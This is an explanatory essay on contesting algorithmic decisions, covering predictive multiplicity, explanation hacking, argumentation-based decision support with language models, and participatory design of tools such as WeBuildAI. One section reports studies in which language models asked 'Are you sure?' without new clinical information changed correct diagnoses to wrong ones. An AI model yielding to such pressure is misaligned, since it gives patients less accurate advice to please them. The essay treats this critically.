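For many tasks, developers can build several models that are about equally accurate overall but give different answers for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found this among cardiovascular risk models in English primary care. The usual performance measures hardly changed between models, but individual patients' predicted risks varied widely. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* cites the same pattern for Framingham and QRISK2, two plain statistical scores for cardiovascular disease.

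Suppose the health service tested ten points formulas and all were about equally good at finding people who later fell. A man of 82 has had one fall and lives with his wife. The formula in use gives him three points. Another formula gives three points for a fall and two for his age, which makes five. Altogether, four of the ten would recommend a visit. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, summarise this as a conflict ratio:

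c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

where n₁ is the number of models in favour and n₀ the number against. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The man's ratio is 0.4.

Freiesleben and colleagues use the same quantity to show why disagreement among formulas supports a challenge. Six of the ten formulas are wrong about the man if he should get a visit, and four are wrong if he shouldn't, so a formula picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. The argument holds only if the record is correct and the service has no good reason to prefer its own formula.

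This is a strong reason for a nurse to look at his case but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because a figure that cannot exceed 50% never shows that a decision is more likely wrong than right. He would have a stronger argument for reversal if nine of the ten formulas recommended a visit and the service happened to use the tenth. But the conflict ratio would then fall to 0.1, so the service should also tell him how many of the alternatives disagree with the formula it uses.

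The measured disagreement depends on which models count as alternatives. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same sample, the trees agreed too often. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on a different random draw from the sample, came much closer to the true level of disagreement. A supplier that varies only minor settings could therefore report too little disagreement. A supplier could also report too much by including less accurate models. In a test on American employment data, the best tree was right in 77.6% of cases, and the researchers accepted any tree within ten percentage points of it. A service could fairly reply that a model that gives a different answer but has only 68% accuracy is a worse model.

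Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that many similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. They propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. The health service could similarly visit everyone whom any of its formulas selects, but it would need more nurses. The remaining disagreement is unlikely to be evenly spread. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work showing that disagreement is greatest near the cut-off and disproportionately affects minority groups.

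When software only advises, disagreement between models may not affect the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a ten-step scale, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The margin of error still allows for an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter when only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The university also used no cut-off, and its officers read essays and recommendation letters. If a clerk instead refuses everyone below five points, the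 choice of model can determine whether an applicant is refused.

Agreement between models can also be falsely reassuring. For example, a 70-year-old woman who lives with her son may have told nobody about her three falls. Every formula gives her zero points, so the conflict ratio is zero, even though all the formulas use the same false record.

### Inaccurate and selective explanations

An explanation can misdescribe the model. LIME fits a simple sum to a model that may be much more complicated, and the sum may fit badly. If it wrongly shows that recorded falls lower a person's chance of a visit, she could use her appeal to dispute something the model never did. Freiesleben and colleagues accept a LIME result as evidence of an error only if the sum follows the model closely enough. An affected person can't check this alone, so the service should measure the fit and disclose it.

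A decision-maker can choose, from many true counterfactual explanations, the ones that serve its own interests. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. For example, an employer could tell every rejected applicant that a doctorate would have secured the job. Requiring the employer to give the main reason for the decision would not solve this, because an applicant's race may have made the difference without being the main reason.

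Huang and Grote would let people ask a limited number of questions of their own choosing. Behm could ask about his test result and then about his race. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. That is a weak reason to restrict questions about the home-visit formula, which the service could publish.

People also need to know what to ask. A case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes could suggest questions, much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about habits the patient hadn't thought relevant. This would cost more than sending automatic letters. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training extra models and reading additional evidence is also expensive, but reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. They add that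 European data protection law arguably already entitles people to this evidence.

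## Can a system weigh an objection and revise its advice?

In computational argumentation, researchers write programs that store the reasons for and against a recommendation separately and calculate the recommendation from them. A person can then add an objection, such as the woman's failing eyesight, and see how it affects the recommendation. Somebody has to judge how much the objection should count.

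### The arithmetic of an objection

The recommendation is a claim, such as "refer to hospital". Some arguments support it, others attack it, and arguments can also support or attack each other. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A formula then turns the base scores into final strengths.

One widely used formula, DF-QuAD, comes from work on engineering design. Rago, Toni and colleagues describe a choice between central control of a room's ventilation and control by the people in it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. DF-QuAD avoids the abrupt changes in a claim's strength that an older formula for such debates could produce. Under the older formula, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporter might have a strength of 0, and adding one weak supporter could raise it to a fairly high value.

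Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give the formulas in full, and two of the people who devised DF-QuAD are among the co-authors. The first step combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, vₐ, and all its supporters into another, vₛ. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ the combined strength is

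F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

and it is 0 if there are none. The second step starts from the base score v₀ and moves it:

- if vₐ ≥ vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ · (vₐ − vₛ)
- if vₛ > vₐ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) · (vₛ − vₐ)

The calculation begins with the arguments that nobody has answered, whose final strength is their base score, and works towards the claim.

A program advises a doctor to send an elderly man who is short of breath to hospital. The claim that he should go has a neutral base score of 0.5. A low blood oxygen reading supports the claim with a score of 0.8, and the fact that his daughter, a nurse, can watch him at home attacks it with a score of 0.4. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7.

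The man replies that his hands were freezing when the doctor clipped the sensor to his finger, which can make the reading too low. His objection attacks the supporter and has a base score of 0.5. The supporter's score falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Support and attack are now equal, so the claim's score returns to 0.5.

| | Before the objection | After it |
|---|---|---|
| His hands were cold | – | 0.5 |
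| His oxygen reading was low | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| His daughter can watch him | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refer to hospital | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Anyone with a calculator can trace the drop from 0.7 to 0.5 to the man's remark about his hands. A doctor who finds the remark less convincing can enter 0.2 instead, and the claim ends at 0.62. The doctor can also see that the result depends heavily on the reading, so it would be sensible to warm the man's hands and take it again.

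Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim never strengthens it, and adding one in its favour never weakens it. However, an objection may have no effect. If the claim also had a supporting argument with a strength of 1, the combined support would be 1 regardless of the oxygen reading, and the claim would stay at 0.8 after the man's objection. A rival formula, the quadratic energy model, avoids this because it satisfies a stricter property that *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) calls strict monotonicity. An agency that uses DF-QuAD could get the same protection by keeping every base score above 0 and below 1.

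### Language models that write the arguments

In the argumentative language models that Freedman and colleagues built, a large language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a longer version, it also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of those. The model rates how convincing each argument is, and DF-QuAD uses the ratings to calculate the claim's final strength. The program accepts the claim if that strength is above 0.5.

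The test used 500 claims from each of three sources: common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical board exams. Half the claims were true. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the short version. "Chain of thought" means the model reasons step by step in text before it answers.

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments, model also rates the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
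|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought and can also be explained and contested. The last column weakens this conclusion, because the method keeps up only when the model first rates the claim itself. Without that rating, it loses seven to nine percentage points. A good part of the accuracy therefore seems to come from a number with no argument behind it. A patient can dispute the remark about the daughter, but a starting score of 0.7 for "refer to hospital" comes with no reason she could dispute.

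They also describe the arguments as a faithful explanation, because the verdict follows from them by calculation. A chain of thought has no such guarantee, since the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. But the guarantee covers only the calculation, not why the language model chose those arguments or rated one at 0.8.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that trains the language model for the task. The program can answer "uncertain" when the final strength lies between one third and two thirds. This rule is better for the man with cold hands, because his objection would change the advice from "refer" to "uncertain", whereas the earlier cut-off would reject the referral. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the system got 67.7% of 750 claims right, against 65.9% for the best version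 that answered directly. On 1,746 real-world claims, scored by accuracy averaged over the three verdicts, the best argumentative version reached 47.1% and the best direct one 48.5%. The trained program allows only one layer of arguments, all aimed at the claim itself, so it cannot represent the man's objection, which was aimed at the oxygen reading.

### One correction for every patient

In these programs, a successful objection changes only one case, so the same mistake may recur with the next patient. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval that lets people challenge the general rules. A language model reads clinical guidelines in advance and writes a general set of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as the tumour affecting a certain part of the brain.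 For a particular patient, the program removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply and evaluates the rest. Changing a shared argument therefore affects every patient who meets its condition.

The researchers tested ArgEval on advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist helped write and then reviewed. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of these answers, compared with 86.3% when the same language model was asked directly. The worst version matched only 44.3%. The marking was also generous, because a score of 0.4 counted as correct both for treatments classed as "maybe recommended" and for those classed as "not recommended".

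They then took a middling version of the program and corrected it on a single patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. They strengthened the arguments against the high dose and weakened those for it. They also reworded two descriptions so that the program recognised a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason against surgery. Across all the patients, the match rate rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, slightly above the rate for the same language model asked directly.

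This shows that an objection from one case can improve advice for many others, as the one about basement flats did in the flood. But the researchers made the corrections themselves, using an answer key, on a version that had plenty of room to improve. A patient would be arguing from her own case and could make the advice worse for people unlike her. Before a change to a shared argument takes effect, a reviewer should test it on past cases to see whose advice it changes.

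### "Are you sure?"

People can already object to a chatbot's advice by typing a reply, and the chatbot may well change its answer. In *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026), Samsel and colleagues tested ten language models on short written clinical cases, asking "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall diagnostic accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. It does not report the size of the drop, so the result does not show how often a patient would be harmed.

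*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated consultations with six models, using 1,273 exam cases. Conversation alone changed accuracy by at most six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the simulated patients reasoned in biased ways.

A chatbot that gives way like this isn't contestable, even though its answer is easy to change. "Are you sure?" doesn't correct the patient's record, supply anything the model overlooked or show that an equally good model disagrees, which are the kinds of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for a reversal. If the question changes the answer anyway, a patient confident enough to ask it will get different advice from a shy one with the same illness, and no one can work out afterwards what justified the change. In the hospital example, the question would leave the claim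 at 0.7 because it isn't an argument and the formula has no term for it.

A user can still pressure the system into changing its answer without giving a new reason. DF-QuAD treats every argument as a separate reason. If the man makes his point about cold hands twice in different words and both versions go in at 0.5, their combined strength is 0.75. The strength of the oxygen reading then falls to 0.2 and that of the claim to 0.4, so someone has to merge the duplicates. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where users can add arguments and move a slider to set how convincing each one is. A user who moves enough sliders can get almost any answer. A doctor could check the slider settings, which stay visible, but when advice affects other people, the objector shouldn't have the final say on the scores.

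### Who sets the base scores?

In most of these programs the language model scores the arguments. Freedman and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that rating an argument is subjective and that people would probably disagree widely. The later work on trained models measured how much an untrained model's scores varied when the same argument was reworded. The variance was 0.013, a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the hospital example, a deviation of that size in either direction could change whether the program advises a referral. If the man's objection scores 0.39, the claim ends just above 0.54, and if the same objection in other words scores 0.61, the claim ends just below 0.46.

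Training made the scores steadier, but the version that gave the most correct verdicts on the 750 claims was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments from good to poor. A score can help a program reach the right verdict without being a fair measure of the argument, so a patient whose objection gets a low score will want to know whether the score reflects the quality of the objection.

A system can also weigh objections without most of the numbers. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue in which the institution defends its decision and the person affected replies, until one of them has no strong argument left. Bare assertions are the weakest kind of argument, and perceived facts, such as the age on an identity card, are the strongest. The setting determines how the kinds in between are ranked. An institution might say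 that an applicant is too old for a youth loan because she is over 18, and she might answer that the rules make an exception for unemployed people under 25. If the exception exists, she wins, and no one has to give either argument a precise numerical weight.

The institution still has to decide which kinds of argument it will hear. Dignum and colleagues suggest arguments about values, factual errors and comparisons with similar people, among others, and would let people contest the list itself. Their proposal is conceptual and has not been trialled. Freiesleben and colleagues judge Algocate, an earlier tool of this type, difficult to use in practice because it needs a complete logical statement of the institution's rules and a ranking of argument strengths. A loan office might be able to provide these, but the rules for deciding who needs a hospital bed are much harder to write down.

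### From the laboratory to the clinic

A user has to attach an objection to the argument it disputes. The man with cold hands was disputing the oxygen reading, so he would have to attach his remark to that argument and not to the claim. If he says instead that he would rather die at home, he is giving a different kind of reason, and no guideline can determine whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.9. ArgLLM-App can turn a chat message into a supporting or attacking argument, but the patient would need to check that the program had interpreted his message correctly.

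Questions might help people find their arguments. ArgEval's language model worked from a list of questions written with a medical expert, such as whether anything about the patient is a reason against the treatment and whether a better alternative exists. A nurse could ask a patient the same questions in plain words. Nobody has shown that this helps. The papers on argumentative language models, their trained successor and ArgEval all leave tests with users to future work, and the paper on ArgLLM-App reports no such tests.

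None of these papers describes a clinic or public agency using such a system. Rago and colleagues say that the older formula DF-QuAD improved on proved useful in several engineering design applications. But engineers comparing ventilation systems know the subject and can take their time, while a patient disputing a referral may have neither the knowledge nor the time. ArgLLM-App also accepts only one user at a time, so a patient and a doctor couldn't yet use it to argue over the same referral.

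## How much control does a community gain by helping to build a tool?

A patient who disputes a referral is challenging the output of a tool whose purpose, inputs and weights somebody else chose. Affected people can also take part earlier, while those choices are being made. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces this practice to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where designers began involving workers in planning their jobs and workplaces. How much control people gain depends mainly on what the organisation has to do when they disagree with it.

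### Four forms of participation

Suppose the council that ranks flooded homes wants residents to help design its tool. In a *consultation*, the council asks residents which facts should count and then decides alone. In *joint design*, residents and developers work on the formula and test drafts together, but the council can reject anything they produce. With *shared decisions*, residents settle part of the formula, such as how much a disability counts compared with a metre of floodwater, and the council can't change that part without them. With *ownership*, a residents' association holds the data and the contract with the supplier, so it can change the tool or switch it off.

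Joint design can take far more of people's time than a consultation without giving them more power over the result. *WeBuildAI* distinguishes "mediated" from "direct" participation. In mediated participation, designers collect people's views and make the final choices, which suits an organisation that wants feedback but full control. In direct participation, people's input goes straight into the algorithm, and the organisation gives up some control. Lee and colleagues recommend direct participation where the organisation depends on people's trust or where a community already governs itself.

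*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how citizens share decisions about a public budget. They define the fields in which projects should have an impact, then vote online on how much of the budget to reserve for those fields rather than for individual votes, and on how much weight each field gets. The software uses the results as parameters, so they affect which projects receive money.

Liu and Liu would give people more authority over a tool when the stakes are higher. If a tool has little impact and is easy to avoid, people need only be able to give advice and get a reasoned reply from the institution. For a consequential tool, representatives should help decide the conditions of use, what to monitor first and what triggers a review. If a tool has a high impact, affects people's rights or is practically unavoidable, Liu and Liu propose a formal power to demand reconsideration or pause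 its use. The group would hold this power, so one patient couldn't veto a service that others share. By this standard, consultation alone isn't enough for a flood ranking that nobody can opt out of.

### Citizens' juries on explanations

A consultation can also ask whether people want explanations at all, as did the two UK citizens' juries that van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021. Those juries favoured accuracy over explainability. The jurors had much more time to think than survey respondents do, but they were few and were judging scenarios. Liu and Liu regard the result as useful for further deliberation, but not as proof that an institution's use of AI is legitimate or benefits patients. They also hold that majority support cannot waive safety obligations or protections against discrimination.

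What a consultation finds also depends on the question people are asked, so whoever chooses the question has considerable influence over the result. In a 2023 national survey of US adults, which Liu and Liu cite, 62.7% said it was "very true" that it is important to be notified when AI is used in their care. This is compatible with the juries' view, because a patient may accept a model that nobody can explain and still want to know that the hospital used it. The juries had to weigh explanation against accuracy, a trade-off that a clinic with a simple points table may never face.

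### How WeBuildAI turns opinions into votes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When Lee and colleagues began their study, staff called dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance. The researchers let the people involved in the service settle that question, though a dispatcher would still make each final decision.

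Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six represented donors. Fifteen of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

The researchers first selected eight factors from earlier interviews with people involved in the service. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. From these choices, software estimated the participant's weights in a simple sum:

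u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here each x is a fact about a recipient, scaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight inferred from the participant's choices. The researchers also tried neural networks and other more complicated methods, but the simple sum predicted choices best.

For example, a volunteer's choices might imply a weight of −0.6 for travel time and 0.8 for poverty. A pantry half an hour away in a very poor area has a travel time of 0.5 and a poverty rate of 0.8 on these scales, so it scores −0.3 + 0.64 = 0.34. A youth centre six minutes away in a better-off area, with values of 0.1 and 0.2, scores −0.06 + 0.16 = 0.10. The volunteer's model would send the food to the pantry.

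Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and compare it with the model the software had learned. Of the 15 who did, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, while her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time. She kept the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. The way researchers ask for people's views can therefore change which views end up in the tool.

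For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The Borda rule, a voting method, combines the rankings. With three organisations, the first in each ranking gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The organisation with the most points in total comes first.

Participants also said how much influence each group should have. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Suppose that all the models within each group agree about a carload of bread:

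| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Youth centre | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Youth centre | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth centre |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Youth centre | Shelter |

The youth centre gets 46 × 2 + 24 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 127 points, the pantry gets (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108, and the shelter gets 46 + 19 = 65. The software therefore recommends the youth centre, even though three of the four groups, with 54 of the 100 votes, put the pantry first. The pantry loses because the staff, who hold the other 46 votes, rank it last. If every group had the same number of votes, the pantry would win with six points, against four for the youth centre and two for the shelter. The voting rule and the division of votes can thus affect the result as much as the groups' preferences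 do.

### What the participants gained

The researchers tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018.

| Result | Dispatchers' choices | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the receiving area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
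| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas, without longer drives. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food an organisation could handle, but it couldn't show whether organisations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have signed up to drive it. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may come simply from breaking the dispatchers' habits. The increase in donations to poor areas is better evidence that the participants' priorities mattered. *WeBuildAI* credits participatory design with improving the distribution, but the test didn't include an algorithm designed by staff alone, which might have done just as well.

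The participants had real power over the weights. They also influenced how the votes were divided, although the staff helped make that decision and benefited from it. Each of the three staff models carried about 15 votes, compared with three for each model from a recipient organisation. Nearly all the participants gave the staff the most influence because the staff knew the whole operation. The researchers chose the Borda rule and then asked participants what they thought of it. Many liked it, but three found it hard to think of an alternative. The participants' approval would be stronger evidence for the rule if they had seen the bread go to different places under different rules.

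The people who eat the food had the most at stake but no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations, including one from an animal shelter, spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version through teaching and targeted recruitment.

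Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly game the system, because one person's model affects future donations so indirectly. The same indirectness limits their control. A pantry worker can't predict whether her answers will bring more food to her clients, and she can't easily use them to correct a recommendation that seems wrong. The interface helps with this by showing the dispatcher how each group ranked an organisation on average. One volunteer hoped this would lead the staff to reconsider when other groups disagreed with them. To change the rule after launch, a participant would need to be able to update her model, which the researchers had not yet explored.

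### Protecting a minority

Sharing a decision is harder when people disagree. A common shortcut is to average everyone's weights, which can leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 60% of a community wants the weights θ and 40% wants the exact opposite, −θ. The average is 0.6θ − 0.4θ = 0.2θ. Multiplying every weight by 0.2 doesn't change the order of a list, so the tool always ranks cases as the majority would, and the minority loses every comparison.

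Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a fairer standard. Over time, a group that makes up 40% of the voters should agree with the tool on at least 40% of its comparisons between two cases. They prove that a different kind of average, the angular mean, meets this standard if the cases are spread evenly in every direction. It treats each set of weights as a direction and finds the direction θ* that minimises

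Σ αᵢ · angle(θ*, θᵢ)²

where αᵢ is the share of voters who want the weights θᵢ. In the example, the two groups point 180 degrees apart. The angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority, so it agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%. The guarantee covers the long run, and no fixed set of weights can give it for every single list. A flood victim would care more about this week's list than about her group's average over ten years.

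Baharav and colleagues tested several rules on three sets of real preferences, including those from the food charity. The participants' views were so similar that every rule did well. When the researchers selected the data to create more disagreement, the angular mean treated minorities much better than the ordinary average did, and often better than Borda.

The success of the Borda vote in Pittsburgh is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work in a divided community, and Lee and colleagues say that polarised opinion still needs to be studied. The agreement may partly reflect who took part. The charity recruited people by emailing its contacts, all but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

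### Smoke in Pittsburgh and weeds in Kakadu

Residents can also contribute evidence. In other Pittsburgh projects, Hsu and colleagues worked with people who reported bad smells and labelled images of industrial smoke. This work influences what software can detect, and it can give a neighbourhood evidence to put before officials. It doesn't give residents a vote on whether a regulator inspects a plant or fines its owner, so they still have to persuade officials to act.

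In Australia's Kakadu National Park, the Traditional Owners who helped to build the tool already had power over the land, which they manage jointly with a government agency, Parks Australia. According to The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site, para grass, a fast-growing African weed introduced as cattle feed, displaces native plants on wetlands where the Bininj owners find food.

Indigenous rangers directed drones that filmed Kakadu National Park, according to *AI transforms Kakadu management* from Australia's National Environmental Science Program, a partner in the project. The partners labelled and interpreted the footage using Indigenous knowledge, scientific research and Microsoft's image-recognition software. The rangers could see the results on a dashboard, according to Government News' *AI meets Indigenous intelligence in Kakadu*.

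Robinson, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *Coproduction mechanisms to weave Indigenous knowledge, artificial intelligence, and technical data*, present the aim as Indigenous-led decision-making about how to care for the land, including how to control the weed. NESP's *Using Bininj Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (2021) links the owners' knowledge to those decisions more directly, with a chapter on using the owners' indicators as triggers for management decisions. If the owners decide which change in a wetland should prompt action, they influence the decision rule as well as the data, which gives them more control than labelling images for somebody else's purpose.

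The owners' power over the land doesn't automatically extend to the software. A dashboard gives rangers access to results, but it doesn't determine who may copy the footage, retrain the model or keep using it when a partnership ends. A community that wants to own its tool needs a written agreement on those rights. The descriptions of the project come largely from its partners, so they are weaker evidence of its effects than an independent evaluation would be.

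Later developments suggest that the owners' influence over research has grown. *Indigenous-led research strategy unveiled to guide Kakadu's future* (Brennan, 2025) reports on the park's first Indigenous-led research strategy, which sets priorities for the next decade. Kakadu Traditional Owners also helped write a paper, announced by NESP (2026), which recommends that research partnerships follow Indigenous priorities and support shared decision-making. These developments concern research in the park generally and don't show whether rangers still use the drone model.

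### Can participation lend cover to a settled plan?

Critics object that organisations often invite people in only after making the important choices. A hospital could, for example, hold workshops on the wording of a notice without asking participants whether it should use the tool. Liu and Liu, drawing on earlier studies of clinical AI, warn that patients, communities and frontline clinicians may have only limited, late or advisory influence over a system's purposes, its trade-offs and the conditions for changing or withdrawing it. Participation can then make the system look legitimate while harmful choices go unjustified.

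The food charity's experience shows why this worry is reasonable even when an organisation means well. Eight participants came to see the charity more favourably or sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. *WeBuildAI* welcomes this change because it can make people more tolerant of trade-offs. But a benefits agency could use the same kind of session to make a cut easier to accept, so greater trust after a workshop is poor evidence that participants gained power.

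One volunteer, however, came to trust the charity less, though she still considered the algorithm fair. She saw from the other models that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. Because the researchers showed her the staff's weights, she could make a specific objection. An organisation that wanted only approval would have had good reason to withhold those weights.

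Defenders can reply that limited participation is better than none. Lee and colleagues recall that Boston dropped software for setting school start times after a public backlash. Its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities but had overlooked other things that mattered to the affected families and schools. Participation can also correct an organisation's mistakes without giving anyone a vote. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member then questioned how much weight she had put on travel time, and suggested that she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large organisations.

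This is a good defence of consulting people, but it doesn't justify calling a consultation a shared decision. Liu and Liu want institutions to document how people's input influenced decisions, which would make it easier to tell a useful consultation from an empty one. If nothing in the plan changed after months of meetings, the institution should have to explain why. It also shouldn't treat silence as consent, because abstaining can be a form of participation, as *Power to the People?* (2022) points out.

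People can sometimes gain more by building a tool of their own. Amazon set up Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so that workers could not share information about the people who hired them. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a separate tool, Turkopticon, exposed bad employers and helped workers act together for better jobs. The workers gained influence without helping to design Amazon's platform. This kind of influence depends on organising, which is hard for patients on a waiting list because most of them never meet.

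### Tools built on somebody else's model

Many newer tools rely on a general-purpose language model that a large company trained before the community became involved. 412 Food Rescue has used one such tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, since May 2025. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it sorts volunteers' comments into seven kinds of problem, such as a closed food pantry or wrong directions. The tool then ranks donors and recipients for staff to follow up and suggests corrections to the directions.

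The researchers interviewed three of the charity's organisers about what they needed and derived the categories from 250 of the volunteers' comments. They then wrote instructions for the model and gave it a few worked examples for each category. The tool's F1 score, a combined measure of finding real problems and avoiding false alarms, fell by about 4% without the detailed guidelines and by about 2% without the examples. Most of the tool's ability to sort comments therefore came from a model that nobody at the charity had helped to train.

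But the charity still controls some important choices, including what counts as a problem. A recipient's place on the follow-up list depends on the share of trips after which a volunteer reported a relevant problem or gave less than the full four points. So a pantry that regularly gets three points could rise to the top of the list. The charity can change this rule without access to OpenAI's model, and the pantries could reasonably ask for a say in it, as they had in the earlier project.

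The charity can also change suppliers. In the researchers' tests, Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, had an F1 score of 86.7% and cost about $10 a year, compared with 89.8% and $15 for GPT-4o mini. An organisation that keeps its own instructions and a set of labelled comments can test a replacement before switching. This gives it some bargaining power, but no say in how the models behave in the first place.

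Companies do use people's preferences to train these models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, much as the charity's participants compared pairs of recipients. But developers usually pool the answers anonymously. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that pooling can give minority groups too little weight. WeBuildAI keeps each person's model separate, so participants can see whose views lost.

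Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a way to combine separate preferences and limit the harm to any group. They summarise a model's behaviour by its impact, ψ, a list of how far its choices favour each feature that people care about. If θₙ contains the weights that person *n* gives those features, the benefit to that person is

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

A developer can then look for the impact with the greatest total benefit, excluding any that would leave a person or group worse off than an agreed limit. The method assumes that a weighted sum of known features can represent what each person wants. It also needs a developer who is willing to collect people's preferences separately and apply the limit. Mathematically, a general-purpose model could take a minority's interests into account, but a neighbourhood group that rents access to the model can't make the developer do so.

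Another approach is to build a system from many smaller models that different people contribute. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the contributed models could vote on decisions by the Borda rule, as in WeBuildAI. The researchers say that they assembled and ran their systems centrally and did not put collective governance into practice. They also mention that a system could weight decisions by how much each model contributes, which would reward useful work but favour organisations that can afford to train good models. A food pantry with no model to contribute would have no vote, even if many people depended on the result.

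## What does the law already require?

A charity and a team of researchers chose to give the food pantries in Pittsburgh votes, but the law can require an organisation to explain a result or hear an objection. Legislators wrote much of this law for fully automated decisions, so an organisation may owe the person affected less when a nurse or a clerk takes part in the decision.

### What European data protection law gives a patient

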